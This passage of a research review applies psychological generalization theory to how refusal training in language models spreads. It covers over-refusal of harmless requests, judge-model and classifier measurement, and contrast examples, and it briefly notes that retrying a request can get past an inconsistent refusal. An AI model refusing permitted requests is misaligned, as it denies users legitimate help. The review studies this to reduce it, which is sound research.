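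All 13 models had a lower criterion under the prompts that put refusing first than under those that put answering first, with averages of .302 and .553. At the first average, a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the average in the study, would refuse 82% of harmful and 7% of harmless requests. At the second, it would refuse 74% and 4%. The models differed far more from one another. Among the ten that took the full test of 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests, d′ ranged from 0.98 for a DeepSeek model to 3.02 for Gemma-4-31B.

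Because of the cost, Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on only 28 to 30 requests each. The models' d′ values of 3.14, 2.88 and 4.08 are therefore a poor basis for ranking them. The main result doesn't depend on these models, since the figures for prompt family are .360 and .063 without them. With all 13 models limited to the same 28 requests, 8 of them harmful, the figures were .215 and .060.

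Training can also move the criterion without much effect on discriminability. Dong and colleagues added a pattern to models' internal activity that made them more likely to act, then trained a copy of each model to imitate the altered version. In four models, this training shifted the criterion with no significant change in discriminability. Training on correct answers raised discriminability and also moved the criterion. Adding Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests as well, so the direction may work partly by shifting the criterion.

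A rise in refusals of untrained requests after refusal training is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned what those requests have in common with the trained ones.

### What counts as a refusal

Suppose a user asks for the fraudulent email and the model replies, "I can't write that, but I can help you warn customers about emails like it." Researchers disagree about whether this is a refusal. Gupta and Tanwisuth label a reply "safe help" if it declines but offers a concrete safe alternative, and they count safe help as not refusing when they calculate d′. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, counts an offer to do a different task as a refusal because the user doesn't get what they asked for. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, counts partial refusals as refusals in the main analysis but not under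 a stricter definition.

How a study classifies partial refusals can change its conclusions. Gondil asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the request in a fresh conversation. In the main analysis, GPT-5.2 predicted its own behavior correctly 88.9% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%. Under the stricter definition of refusal, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8%, while Llama's barely changed, at 79.7%. Llama tends to refuse outright or answer fully, so it has few partial refusals to reclassify.

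The easiest way to count refusals is to look for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" at the start of a reply. Jordan compared this method with the verdicts of judge models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets. Phrase matching gave a refusal rate of 32.8% for GPT-5 mini, against 20.9% from the judges, because this model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, phrase matching gave a lower rate than the judges did, 7.0% against 11.5%, because the model phrases its refusals conversationally. GPT-5 mini therefore refuses almost five times as often as Opus 5 when measured by phrase matching, but less than twice as often when measured by the judges.

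Judge models read the whole reply, but they make mistakes too. Jordan used two judges from companies other than the tested model's and told them to classify each reply by what it delivered, however it was framed. Jordan then labeled 100 replies by hand, most of them chosen because judges were likely to get them wrong. The two judges agreed on 89 replies, and Jordan's label matched theirs on 81 of those. In seven of the other eight, the judges labeled the reply a refusal and Jordan labeled it an answer. Finer categories are harder to judge. One person who checked 105 replies using Gupta and Tanwisuth's six labels agreed with the automated label 68.6% of the time, and most of the disagreements involved safe help.

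Some refusals come from the provider's filters rather than the model. A provider may run a separate classifier that stops a request before or during the reply, and another filter that checks the finished text. On Jordan's prompts, the classifier stopped Opus 5 from answering 794 times, and the model refused 790 times. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, the classifier blocked 17.4% and the model refused another 6.2%, so the classifier caused almost three quarters of the model's apparent over-refusal. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had no such blocks.

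A classifier has its own training examples and generalization gradient, so an experimenter measuring how far refusal training has spread through a model has to record the classifier's blocks separately from the model's refusals. The total of the two may be what matters to a user.

### Ceilings and floors

If a model refuses nearly every test request, or nearly none, its refusal rates can show only a shallow gradient. In the example above, moving one unit further from the trained request lowered the refusal rate by 24 percentage points under the higher criterion (from 93% to 69%) but by only 6 points under the lower one (from 99% to 93%), although the evidence fell by the same amount in both cases. With an even lower criterion, the curve would have looked flat over the first few steps.

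Many public tests now have this problem. The six models that Jordan ran on the full set of prompts refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a widely used test of over-refusal. They refused between 59.7% and 98.4% of the requests in three harmful sets. Training that doubled a model's refusal rate on the harmless requests from 0.4% to 0.8% would change one answer out of 250.

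Converting the rates to d′ does not solve this, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. Gupta and Tanwisuth apply a standard correction, which adds half a refusal to each count of refusals and one request to each total, so that

H = (hits + 0.5) / (harmful requests + 1)

and likewise for false alarms. Suppose a model refuses all 8 harmful requests in a small test and none of the 20 harmless ones. The correction gives a d′ of 3.57. With the same perfect record on 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests, it would be 6.02. Near the ceiling, then, d′ depends heavily on the size of the test.

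Harder requests are more informative because they leave room for refusal rates to rise or fall. Jordan's six models refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of the requests in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless requests that models often mistake for harmful ones.

### Smooth averages of all-or-nothing behavior

A smooth gradient may not describe any individual animal, person or request. In *Effects of Averaging Data During Stimulus Generalization*, Migler (1964) trained two rats to press one key and then another for food. The rats had to wait at least six seconds between the two presses when they heard slow clicks, but not when they heard fast ones. Migler then played clicks at intermediate speeds. The median waits were also intermediate, and plotted against click rate they looked like an ordinary generalization gradient. But the individual waits were still either short or long, and faster clicks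 only made the short ones more common.

The same thing happens with people. In *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer*, Verra, Spitzer and colleagues (2026) taught 140 participants that a flower-like shape of medium spikiness was sometimes followed by a scream. The participants then rated how likely a scream was after each of nine shapes, from rounder to spikier. Some rated a new shape the same as the trained one when they had apparently mistaken it for that shape, and near zero otherwise. Since mistakes are more common for similar shapes, their average ratings formed a bell curve. Other participants also had bell-shaped averages, but their individual ratings declined gradually as the shapes became less similar to the trained one.

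An average over people can hide differences in which stimuli they respond to most. Zaman, Struyf and colleagues (2019), in *Probing the role of perception in fear generalization*, showed 40 people a circle and followed it with a painful shock half the time. They then showed circles of seven sizes and asked whether each was the original. Across the group, the "same" answers formed a bell curve around the original size, but only 21 people showed this pattern individually. Another 13 mostly identified the smallest circles as the original, and 6 mostly identified the largest.

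Refusals seem closer to all-or-nothing than gradual. Gondil's 300 requests covered ten sensitive topics and five levels of harm, and each came with two paraphrases. The models refused 0.3% of requests at level 3 (borderline) and 57% at level 4 (likely harmful). The levels are Gondil's own ranking, so the step between them has no fixed size. Gondil also computed d′ values of 2.4 to 3.5, but these measure how well the models predicted their own refusals, not how well they recognized harm.

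Gondil found almost no requests that a model refused 40% to 60% of the time, and concluded that real ambiguity is rare. The design nearly guarantees this result, because each request had three wordings and a model could only refuse 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of them. Better evidence is the number of requests that a model refused in some wordings and answered in others. Out of 300 requests, GPT-5.2 had 75 of these, the two Claude models had 32 to 38 and Llama had 18. So the 57% at level 4 probably averages many requests that a model always refuses with many that it always answers.

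Jordan's data support the same conclusion. Jordan took harmless requests that each of six models had refused once and asked that model each request four more times. Depending on the model, only 1.9% to 15.0% of the requests got both refusals and answers. These shares are rough because the judges disagreed most about the borderline replies. Counting the disputed replies as not refused raises the shares to between 22% and 35%.

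An average refusal rate can hide a difference that matters for security. Suppose a model refuses 50% of the harmful requests at some distance from its training examples. If it refuses each request half the time, a user who sends the same request five times has a 97% chance of getting an answer. If it always refuses half of the requests and always answers the rest, trying again doesn't help, but half of the requests work the first time. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter has to send each request several times and plot each one's refusal rate before averaging.

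### Flat curves

An animal that responds equally to every stimulus may have generalized very widely, or it may be unable to tell the stimuli apart. In the experiment with circles, people mistook a new circle for the trained one on 32% of trials, and they expected a shock more strongly when they made this mistake. They recognized the trained circle itself only 56% of the time. Zaman and colleagues ran another group without the same-or-different question, and its gradient was flatter. Asking people to compare the circles may have made them look more closely.

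A flat curve can also mean that someone has learned nothing. Yu, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2023), in *Humans display interindividual differences in the latent mechanisms underlying fear generalization behaviour*, analyzed two experiments, each with 40 people, who estimated the sizes of circles and rated how much they expected a shock. Using both kinds of data, a statistical model could separate people who hadn't learned which circle predicted the shock from those who had learned it but generalized to almost every circle. In the first experiment, where a shock followed the trained circle half the time, 35% of participants were non-learners and 5% were overgeneralizers. In the second, where a shock followed one circle 83% of the time and never followed another, 10% were non-learners and 7.5% were overgeneralizers. Someone who saw only the first experiment's average curve would have attributed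 its flatness to overgeneralization, though it came mostly from a lack of learning.

Strong gradients in opposite directions can also average out to a flat one. In the study of screaming flowers, about 55% of the gradients rose steadily toward the spikiest shape or toward the roundest, although the participants had only heard the medium shape scream. About three quarters of the people with this pattern said afterward that they had worried about an even more dangerous flower. Verra and colleagues found that misperception was the best explanation for only 15% of gradients, although people generalized less when the shapes were easier to tell apart.

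A language model that refuses both the fraudulent email and the harmless warning may have failed to tell them apart, or it may have distinguished them and refused both anyway. Dong and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by asking models whether it was wise to use a humidifier in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one. A model that ignores the state of the room favors "yes" over "no" by about the same amount in both cases. A model that is merely too ready to act may also say yes both times, but it favors "yes" more strongly for the dry room.

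The same comparison would work for refusals. If the model gives refusal a clearly higher probability for the fraudulent email than for the warning, it distinguishes the two, and a higher criterion could allow the warning. If the probabilities are equal, changing the criterion won't help. If the curve is flat and low, the training may have failed, and checking this requires a comparison with a copy of the model from before the training.

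### Choosing between two responses

Guttman and Kalish's pigeons had one disk to peck. When experimenters train two responses instead, the generalization curve often changes shape. In one experiment in *Searching for nothing*, pigeons learned to choose a "short" key after a 2-second signal and a "long" key after a 6-second one, and most chose correctly about 90% of the time. When tested with other durations, they strongly preferred the "short" key after the shorter signals and the "long" key after the longer ones. This kind of training tends to produce a plateau at each end of the curve, with a transition in between, rather than a peak at each trained duration.

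We can derive the plateaus from ordinary gradients. Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse a request at position 0 on some scale and to answer one at position 4. The tendency to give each response falls exponentially with distance from its own example, as in Shepard's law. If the model refuses in proportion to the relative strength of the two tendencies, its refusal rate at position x is

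e^(−|x|) / [e^(−|x|) + e^(−|x − 4|)] = 1 / [1 + e^(|x| − |x − 4|)]

For every x below 0, |x| − |x − 4| equals −4, so the refusal rate stays at 98% however far the request is from the trained one.

| Position of the request | Tendency to refuse, taken alone | Refusal rate when the only alternative is to answer |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 98% |
| 0 (trained to refuse) | 100% | 98% |
| 1 | 37% | 88% |
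| 2 | 14% | 50% |
| 3 | 5% | 12% |
| 4 (trained to answer) | 2% | 2% |
| 7 | Under 1% | 2% |

The requests at −3 and 3 are equally far from the refused example and have the same tendency to refuse. The model refuses the request at −3 because it is even farther from the answered example, but answers most requests like the one at 3 because the answered example is close by. Bell-shaped tendencies give a similar result, except that the refusal rate keeps rising toward 100% on the far side of the refused example.

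A chat model has to reply to every prompt, so it must choose between refusing and answering, whereas a pigeon with one key can walk away and peck less. The model's training normally includes ordinary answers as well as refusals. A high refusal rate on prompts unlike the refusal examples may therefore mean only that those prompts are even less like the examples of ordinary answers.

If this is right, refusals should stay high across a wide range of harmful requests, drop steeply near the boundary and stay low beyond it. The jump Gondil found, from 0.3% to 57% between neighboring levels of harm, is at least consistent with that. Dong and colleagues found clearer steps when they scored how much an action would help, on a scale from −3 to +3. In most of the models whose criterion they could measure well, the share of "yes" answers jumped between −1 and 0 and was flat on either side. No model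 said yes reliably more often at +3 than at +1.

The calculation above gives an S-shaped curve from similarity alone, so a model that refuses every clearly fraudulent request at the same high rate has not necessarily learned the rule "refuse anything that helps with fraud". According to *Is Generalization General?*, however, psychologists usually take an S-shaped or steadily rising gradient as evidence that people follow a rule, and a bell-shaped one as evidence that they respond to similarity.

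A plateau isn't guaranteed either. Livesey and McLaren (2009), in *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension*, taught people to sort two very similar colors into two categories. They report rule-governed responding but also peak shift, in which the strongest response is to a stimulus beyond the trained one, on the side away from the contrasting stimulus. The two patterns differ most in that region, so distinguishing them in a language model requires testing requests that are more clearly harmful than any in the refusal training.

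## Refusals of harmless requests, and the effect of contrast examples

A developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with fraud but still help with warnings about fraud by including both kinds of request in the training data, the first with refusals and the second with normal answers. The requests for warnings are contrast examples, which are training inputs that resemble the suppressed ones but should get a normal answer. Discrimination training in animals is similar, and it can both steepen a generalization gradient and move its peak.

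Jenkins and Harrison's pigeons are the classic case of steepening. Only the birds that had spent unrewarded time in silence showed a steep drop in responding as tones moved away from the trained pitch. Silence has no pitch, so it gave them no reason to favor higher or lower tones.

Hanson (1959) used a contrast on the same scale as the test stimuli. According to *A step to the left and a jump to the right*, which compares two theories of the result, every pigeon earned food for pecking at a disk lit at 550 nanometers. Four groups also saw a second color that never brought food, at 555, 560, 570 or 590 nanometers. The control group, which saw no second color, pecked most at 550 nanometers, like Guttman and Kalish's birds. The other groups pecked most at shorter wavelengths that they had never seen in training, and this shift was larger when the unrewarded color was closer to the rewarded one.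 Livesey and McLaren add that birds with an unrewarded color of 560 nanometers strongly preferred 540 to 550, but pecked much less at 530 and below.

This displacement is called peak shift. Stevenson (1966) found a matching displacement in the color that pigeons pecked least. Twenty-four pigeons learned that light at 550 nanometers brought food and light at 574 did not. Birds tested on colors around the rewarded one pecked most at 538 and 544 nanometers, and birds tested on colors around the unrewarded one pecked least at 586. When the test colors were 2 nanometers apart instead of 6, the gradients were flatter and the peak shifted less.

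If refusals behaved like pecks, a model would most reliably refuse requests slightly further from the contrast examples than the harmful requests it was trained on. It would most readily answer requests slightly further from the harmful ones than any contrast example was.

### Spence's subtraction

Kenneth Spence had proposed an explanation in 1937, before Hanson's experiment. In his account, discrimination training produces a gradient of excitation around the rewarded stimulus and a gradient of inhibition around the unrewarded one, and the tendency to respond to any stimulus is the excitation minus the inhibition at that stimulus.

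Put the rewarded stimulus at 0 and the unrewarded one at 1, and let both gradients be bell curves of the same width, with the inhibition half as strong as the excitation. The net tendency is

f(x) = e^(−x²/2) − ½ e^(−(x − 1)²/2)

At a peak or a valley the slope is zero, so

−x e^(−x²/2) + ½ (x − 1) e^(−(x − 1)²/2) = 0

Multiplying through by e^(x²/2) and rearranging gives

x = ½ (x − 1) e^(x − 1/2)

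This equation's two solutions are a peak at about −0.29, on the far side of the rewarded stimulus, and a valley at about 1.93, on the far side of the unrewarded one. The calculation therefore produces both of Stevenson's shifts. It also agrees with Hanson's finding about closeness over this range, since moving the unrewarded stimulus out to 2 reduces the peak's shift to 0.11.

The result depends on the shape of the curves. With exponential gradients, the net tendency is e^(−|x|) − ½ e^(−|x − 1|). It equals 0.82 e^x to the left of x = 0, so it rises up to that point, and it falls between 0 and 1. The peak stays exactly on the rewarded stimulus at 0 and the valley on the unrewarded one at 1.

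| Position | Net tendency, bell curves | Net tendency, exponential curves |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| −0.29 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 0 (rewarded) | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 1 (unrewarded) | 0.11 | −0.13 |
| 1.93 | −0.17 | −0.05 |

The same is true of every curve that is steepest at its own stimulus and flattens with distance, as Shepard's theory requires. As we move left from 0, excitation falls at its steepest rate, while inhibition falls more slowly because we are further out on its curve. As long as the two curves have the same shape and inhibition is no stronger than excitation, excitation always falls by more than inhibition does. A bell curve, however, is flat at the top, so a small step away from the rewarded stimulus barely reduces excitation but noticeably reduces inhibition.

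Peak shift in pigeons therefore suggests either that generalization gradients are rounded, a view Ghirlanda and Enquist favor on other grounds, or that responses don't come from simply subtracting one gradient from another. Peak shift in a language model would raise the same two possibilities.

Subtraction also lowers the tendency to respond to the rewarded stimulus itself, from 1 to 0.70 with bell curves and to 0.82 with exponential ones. If contrast examples work this way in refusal training, they should make a model somewhat less likely to refuse the harmful requests as well.

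### How often current models refuse harmless requests

Research on over-refusal relies mainly on two public test sets. XSTest has 250 harmless requests written to look like harmful ones, often by sharing a word with them, such as a question about how to blow up a balloon. OR-Bench has about 80,000 automatically generated harmless requests in ten categories that models commonly refuse. Most researchers use its hard subset, OR-Bench-Hard, which keeps the requests that strong models still refuse.

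The current commercial models in Jordan's tests refused less than 3% of XSTest's harmless requests but up to 45% of those in the newer FalseReject set. So over-refusal has become uncommon on the kind of request developers have known about for years but remains frequent on requests chosen to be difficult.

These figures cannot show what causes over-refusal, because the companies do not publish their training examples. Researchers study the cause by training small open models with a few hundred harmful requests. Those models refuse far more harmless requests than commercial ones do, so the results help explain how refusal spreads but not how often a user will have a harmless request refused.

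### Harmful requests with the harm removed

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested whether models learn to refuse the harmless parts of harmful requests. One example is a request for help making a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. Most of the request is harmless, including the words "Can you help me" and the idea of making a video. Training a model to refuse the whole request could teach it to associate refusal with any of these parts, which Xue and colleagues call refusal triggers.

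To isolate the triggers, they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request to remove only the harm. A request for ways to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents legally. They then gave each rewritten request back to GPT-4o and tried again if it did not answer.

GPT-4o then rewrote each trigger at three levels, each further from the original. At level 1, it could change the wording but kept every person, thing and action. At level 2, it could drop one of these, and at level 3, any number of them. The level 3 version of the filing cabinet request is "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment."

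The experimenters trained models with two methods. They used the simpler one, supervised fine-tuning on prepared refusals, on a version of Llama 3 whose earlier refusal training had been largely undone. They used the other, prefilled fine-tuning, on Llama 2, which already refused many requests. Prefilled fine-tuning puts a few words of agreement before the refusal in each training answer, so that the model learns to refuse even after it has started to comply.

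One version of each method trained the model only on harmful requests with refusals. The other also included ordinary requests with helpful answers, which received 80% of the weight in the training objective. All the requests in the table are harmless, so every refusal is an error.

| Method | Request | Refused before training | After training on refusals only | After training with benign examples |
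|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Supervised | Level 1 | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Supervised | Level 2 | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Supervised | Level 3 | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |
| Prefilled | Trigger | 22.2% | 94.7% | 66.9% |
| Prefilled | Level 1 | 16.6% | 94.4% | 66.1% |
| Prefilled | Level 2 | 14.9% | 92.0% | 62.3% |
| Prefilled | Level 3 | 3.2% | 61.9% | 31.7% |

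Supervised training on refusals only raised the refusal rate by 96.4 percentage points for the triggers and by 94.4 points, or about 98% as much, for level 3, the inputs furthest from the triggers. With benign examples, the rate rose by 67.7 points for the triggers and by 43.4 points, or 64% as much, for level 3. With prefilled training, the increase for level 3 was 81% of the increase for the triggers when training used refusals only, and 64% when it included benign examples.

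This looks like Jenkins and Harrison's result. Training without contrast examples gives a nearly flat gradient, and adding examples that aren't refused makes it steeper. But the rates in the flat gradient are all close to the 100% maximum, which could hide a steeper slope. The percentages fit a test of 248 or 249 requests, so the decline from 100% to 96.4% comes from nine requests.

Converting the rates to z values, as for discriminability, removes much of this compression. Between levels 2 and 3, where no rate is exactly 100%, the supervised model's z value fell by 0.85 (from 2.65 to 1.80) after training on refusals only and by 0.48 after training with benign examples. The first figure is very uncertain because the level 2 rate of 99.6% reflects a single answered request. The prefilled models are further from the ceiling and show the same pattern, with falls of 1.10 and 0.79. On this scale,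 the benign examples made the model less ready to refuse overall but did not steepen the gradient. The slope became visible in the raw rates because they were no longer so close to 100%.

In the prefilled results, Llama 2 refused 22.2% of the triggers before this training but only 3.2% of the level 3 requests, so part of the slope already existed. After subtracting these baseline rates, training only on refusals increased refusals most at level 1 (77.7 points), more than on the triggers themselves (72.6 points). This difference arises because the model already refused the triggers more often before training, so it is not a peak shift.

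The levels also have no common unit, and their order depends on whether one compares wording or content. In the filing cabinet example, the level 2 request is closer to the trigger in wording than the level 1 request, because it omits only the word "legally" while level 1 rephrases the whole sentence. The levels measure how much of the trigger's content remains, and refusals fell mainly when GPT-4o could remove several parts of that content.

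Xue and colleagues counted refusals by matching stock phrases. This probably works better on their models than on commercial ones, because they trained their models to use such phrases.

After prefilled training on refusals only, they also compared Llama 2's hidden states for ordinary chat requests with its hidden states for the triggers, averaging the cosine similarity over the layers from the fifteenth onward. Requests the model refused were more similar to the triggers than requests it answered. They take this as strong evidence that triggers anchor the refusals. The evidence is weaker if the hidden states came from the trained model, as their description suggests. That model refused 94.7% of the triggers, and Arditi and colleagues found that refused requests share a pattern of internal activity, so a request could look similar to the triggers because the model refuses both.

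### Matched contrast examples

If refusals attach to the harmless parts of harmful requests, the best contrast examples should be requests with exactly those parts. Xue and colleagues paired their 248 triggers with helpful answers and trained on both these pairs and the refusals. For comparison, they trained other copies with about 22,000 generic instructions from the widely used Alpaca collection. The table gives the results for Llama 3 after supervised training.

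| Test set | Before training | With 22,000 generic examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests refused** | | | |
| Koala (general chat) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| SQL-1K (database queries) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| **Harmful requests not refused** | | | |
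| SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful half | 80% | 0% | 3% |
| HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

The matched examples reduced over-refusal on all five harmless sets, with about one ninetieth as many examples. Xue and colleagues describe over-refusal as falling below its level before training, but it did not. The model still refused more than half of OR-Bench-Hard. It also complied with more harmful requests than after generic training, which Spence's subtraction would predict, as would many other accounts.

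JailbreakBench is the best set for separating discriminability from readiness to refuse, because its 100 harmless requests mirror its 100 harmful ones. With the standard correction for rates of 0% and 100%, the model's discriminability (d′) was 0.43 before training, 0.88 with generic examples and 1.67 with matched ones. Its criterion rose from −2.14 with generic examples to −0.98 with matched ones. The matched examples therefore made the model less ready to refuse and better at telling the two kinds of request apart. The improvement in d′ was smaller for a Qwen model (from 1.32 to 1.51) and for Llama 3 when Xue and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning (from 2.14 to 2.51). Both comparisons start from a model that refused all 100 harmful requests, so the true starting value may be higher and the gain even smaller.

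After training with generic examples, the model refused 95.8% of the school mathematics problems and 57.2% of the general chat requests. Similarity to the harmful requests cannot explain this difference, because the mathematics problems resemble those requests less than many chat requests do. Xue and colleagues suggest that database queries contain many words, such as "inject" and "drop", that sound dangerous in other contexts, but school mathematics has no such vocabulary.

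A better explanation may be that the harmful requests in the training data differ from Alpaca's instructions in more than harm. They probably also differ in topic, length and style, and a model can use any of these differences to decide when to refuse. It might then refuse a mathematics problem because the problem, though unlike both, is closer to the harmful requests. The matched examples share the topic, length and style of the harmful requests, so the model can tell them apart only by harm. This would also explain why 248 examples with no mathematics in them nearly eliminated refusals of mathematics problems.

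Closeness did matter when Xue and colleagues varied it directly. They replaced the triggers in the training data with their level 2 or level 3 versions and tested the resulting models on Koala and SORRY-Bench. Refusals of Koala's harmless requests rose from 21.1% with the triggers to 54.6% with level 2 and 60.3% with level 3, about as many as with the generic instructions. Compliance on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to 3.5% and 4.2%, respectively. Dropping a single element from each contrast example therefore removed most of the benefit, at least on Koala.

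With generic contrast examples, over-refusal spread less far from the harmful requests after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. Llama 3 trained with reinforcement learning refused none of the mathematics problems and 6.7% of the general chat requests, but it still refused 98.5% of OR-Bench-Hard. Matched examples reduced this last figure to 57.1% and raised compliance on SORRY-Bench from 8.2% to 25.3%. One possible reason for the narrower spread is that the reinforcement learning method penalizes the model for drifting from its original behavior, which discourages refusals that earn no reward.

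### Which part of the training answer matters

Whereas contrast examples change the requests in the training data, *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) changes only the refusals. A typical refusal has a stock opening, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by reasons. Kim and Kim separated the opening from the reasons and trained models on different combinations of the two.

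The experiments used four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with no earlier training as assistants. Each model was trained on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, and only the replies to the harmful requests differed between versions. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, judged the results by reading the whole reply, because a model trained only on reasons often declines without using any refusal phrase. Asked how to blow up a house, for example, such a model warns that this is illegal and dangerous and gives no instructions. The judge counted partial or overcautious answers to harmless requests as failures.

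| Training reply to harmful requests | XSTest harmless requests not properly answered: Llama 3.1 | Same: Mistral | Harmful requests answered (MaliciousInstruct): Llama 3.1 | Same: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, then reasons | 61% | 51% | 2% | 0% |
| Reasons, then stock phrase | 40% | 40% | 4% | 2% |
| Stock phrase only | 52% | 44% | 2% | 1% |
| Reasons only | 29% | 25% | 6% | 6% |
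| Reasons naming the requested act | 20% | 17% | 5% | 8% |
| Reasons in general terms | 34% | 31% | 2% | 3% |

Removing the stock phrase halved over-refusal in both models, and moving it to the end reduced over-refusal by a smaller amount. Reasons that named the act, such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal", also led to fewer false refusals than general ones, such as "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal".

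Some of the improvement may come from the models becoming less ready to refuse any request, harmful or harmless. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, Llama answered 2% whether it was trained on the usual format or on reasons only. Combining these results with those from XSTest, its d′, which measures how well a model separates harmful from harmless requests, rose from 1.77 to 2.61. Mistral answered more of AdvBench after training on reasons only, 4% instead of 1%, and its d′ rose only from 2.30 to 2.43, a difference small enough that it could come from rounding alone. Training on reasons clearly made Llama better at separating the two kinds of request, but it may mainly have made Mistral less ready to refuse.

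To find which words in a harmless request affected the reply, Kim and Kim deleted words one at a time and measured how much the model's uncertainty about the first word of its reply changed. After training with the stock phrase, the most influential words were usually either risky-sounding ones or ones with little meaning. Kim and Kim inspected 79 XSTest requests themselves and judged that the influential words were relevant to the request's meaning in only 7 cases after this training, compared with 78 after training on reasons only.

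In a further experiment, Kim and Kim trained five models, one for each of five risky keywords (drug, kill, money, steal and shoot). In each model's training data, the stock phrase appeared only in replies to harmful requests containing that model's keyword, about 51 of the 256. The other replies gave only reasons. Kim and Kim then tested every model on 50 harmless requests for each of the five keywords.

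| Keyword | Harmless requests answered, reasons only | Answered when the stock phrase went with this keyword | Range when it went with another keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| Kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| Money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| Steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| Shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

In every row, the model answered fewer harmless requests about the keyword that had been paired with the stock phrase. The effect was clearest for "shoot", where the model answered 36 requests instead of 44. For "money", the rate fell to 42% whichever keyword was paired with the phrase, so most of the drop was not specific to "money". The part that was specific is three requests out of 50, and the effect for "kill" is about as small.

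Llama over-refused even when the fixed opening did not express a refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before the reasons, it failed to answer 56% of XSTest's harmless requests properly, nearly as many as with the usual apology. Rotating fifteen different refusal phrases reduced this to 45%, which was better than using a single phrase but still worse than using none. A fixed opening may cause over-refusal because the model can learn when to produce it from a few words of the request. To begin with a reason such as "counterfeiting money is illegal", the model has to use what the request is about.

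Stock opening phrases also encouraged over-refusal without any training. Kim and Kim gave the original models a few sample conversations in the prompt, two of them about safety, and changed only the form of the replies in those two. Llama properly answered 81% of XSTest's harmless requests when these replies gave only reasons and 52% when they began with a stock phrase.

The two studies' findings are fairly consistent. A model can learn to refuse based on any feature that distinguishes the harmful training requests from the others. With matched contrast examples, features unrelated to harm also appear in harmless requests, so the model can't use them to tell when to refuse. Replies that give specific reasons make the features that indicate harm more useful, because the model needs them to predict the words of the reply. Neither study tested the two methods together.

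### What a peak shift in refusals would look like

Matched contrast examples closely resemble the harmful requests, and Hanson's pigeons showed their largest shifts when the two training stimuli were close together. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse to write the fraudulent email to bank customers but to answer the request for a warning. If the model's refusals are peak-shifted, it will most reliably refuse a request that is even less like the warning than the trained one, such as a request for an email that also installs spyware. If the model responds only to similarity, its refusals should then become less reliable as requests become still less like the warning.

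Harm is an awkward scale for this test, because refusals may rise with harm even without contrast examples, much as animals often respond more to louder tones. The experimenter therefore needs a second model trained on the same refusals but no contrast examples, like Hanson's control group. A neutral scale, such as formality, would make the result easier to interpret. One could train a model to refuse rather formal requests and answer slightly less formal ones, then test it on very formal requests. A peak shift would make the model refuse these more often than the requests it was trained to refuse. If the very formal requests were harmless, this would be a new source of over-refusal.

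Refusal rates near 100% would hide the peak, so the experimenter should measure the probability the model gives to a refusal, or choose a model that refuses only some of the time. The spacing of the tests also matters, because Stevenson's shift shrank considerably with closely spaced colors.

Neither Xue and colleagues nor Kim and Kim tested for peak shift. All three levels of rewriting in the refusal-trigger experiment move from a harmful request toward harmless ones, but a peak shift would appear on the other side of the harmful request, farther from the harmless ones. Both groups' harmful test sets lie outside the training data, but neither group ordered those requests by their distance from that data. For refusals, peak shift is therefore only a prediction from the animal work, and theories of peak shift differ on whether a language model should show it.

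The main rival to Spence's account is adaptation-level theory, which holds that an animal or person learns how the rewarded stimulus compares with the average of all the stimuli encountered so far. During the test the average changes, and the preferred stimulus changes with it. This theory can explain a result that Spence's cannot. Thomas and colleagues trained people to respond to the second of 11 light intensities and not to the fourth. When they tested people on all 11, the peak in responding moved toward the fourth instead of away from it.

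*A step to the left and a jump to the right* reports a similar test with 24 students, who pressed a button for one duration of a blue square but not for another. When the tenth of 11 durations was correct and the eighth was not, Spence's account predicted a shift to above 10, and adaptation-level theory predicted a peak at 7.98. The students' responses averaged 9.09, which seems to favor adaptation-level theory. But because only one duration lay above the correct one, a symmetrical gradient around 10 would also have had an average below 10.

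Experimenters can distinguish between the two theories in a language model. If every test request starts a new conversation and the parameters stay fixed, the model carries no running average from one request to the next, so a peak shift would have to come from the training. A shift that appeared only when the model saw many test requests in one long conversation would suggest an adaptation level.

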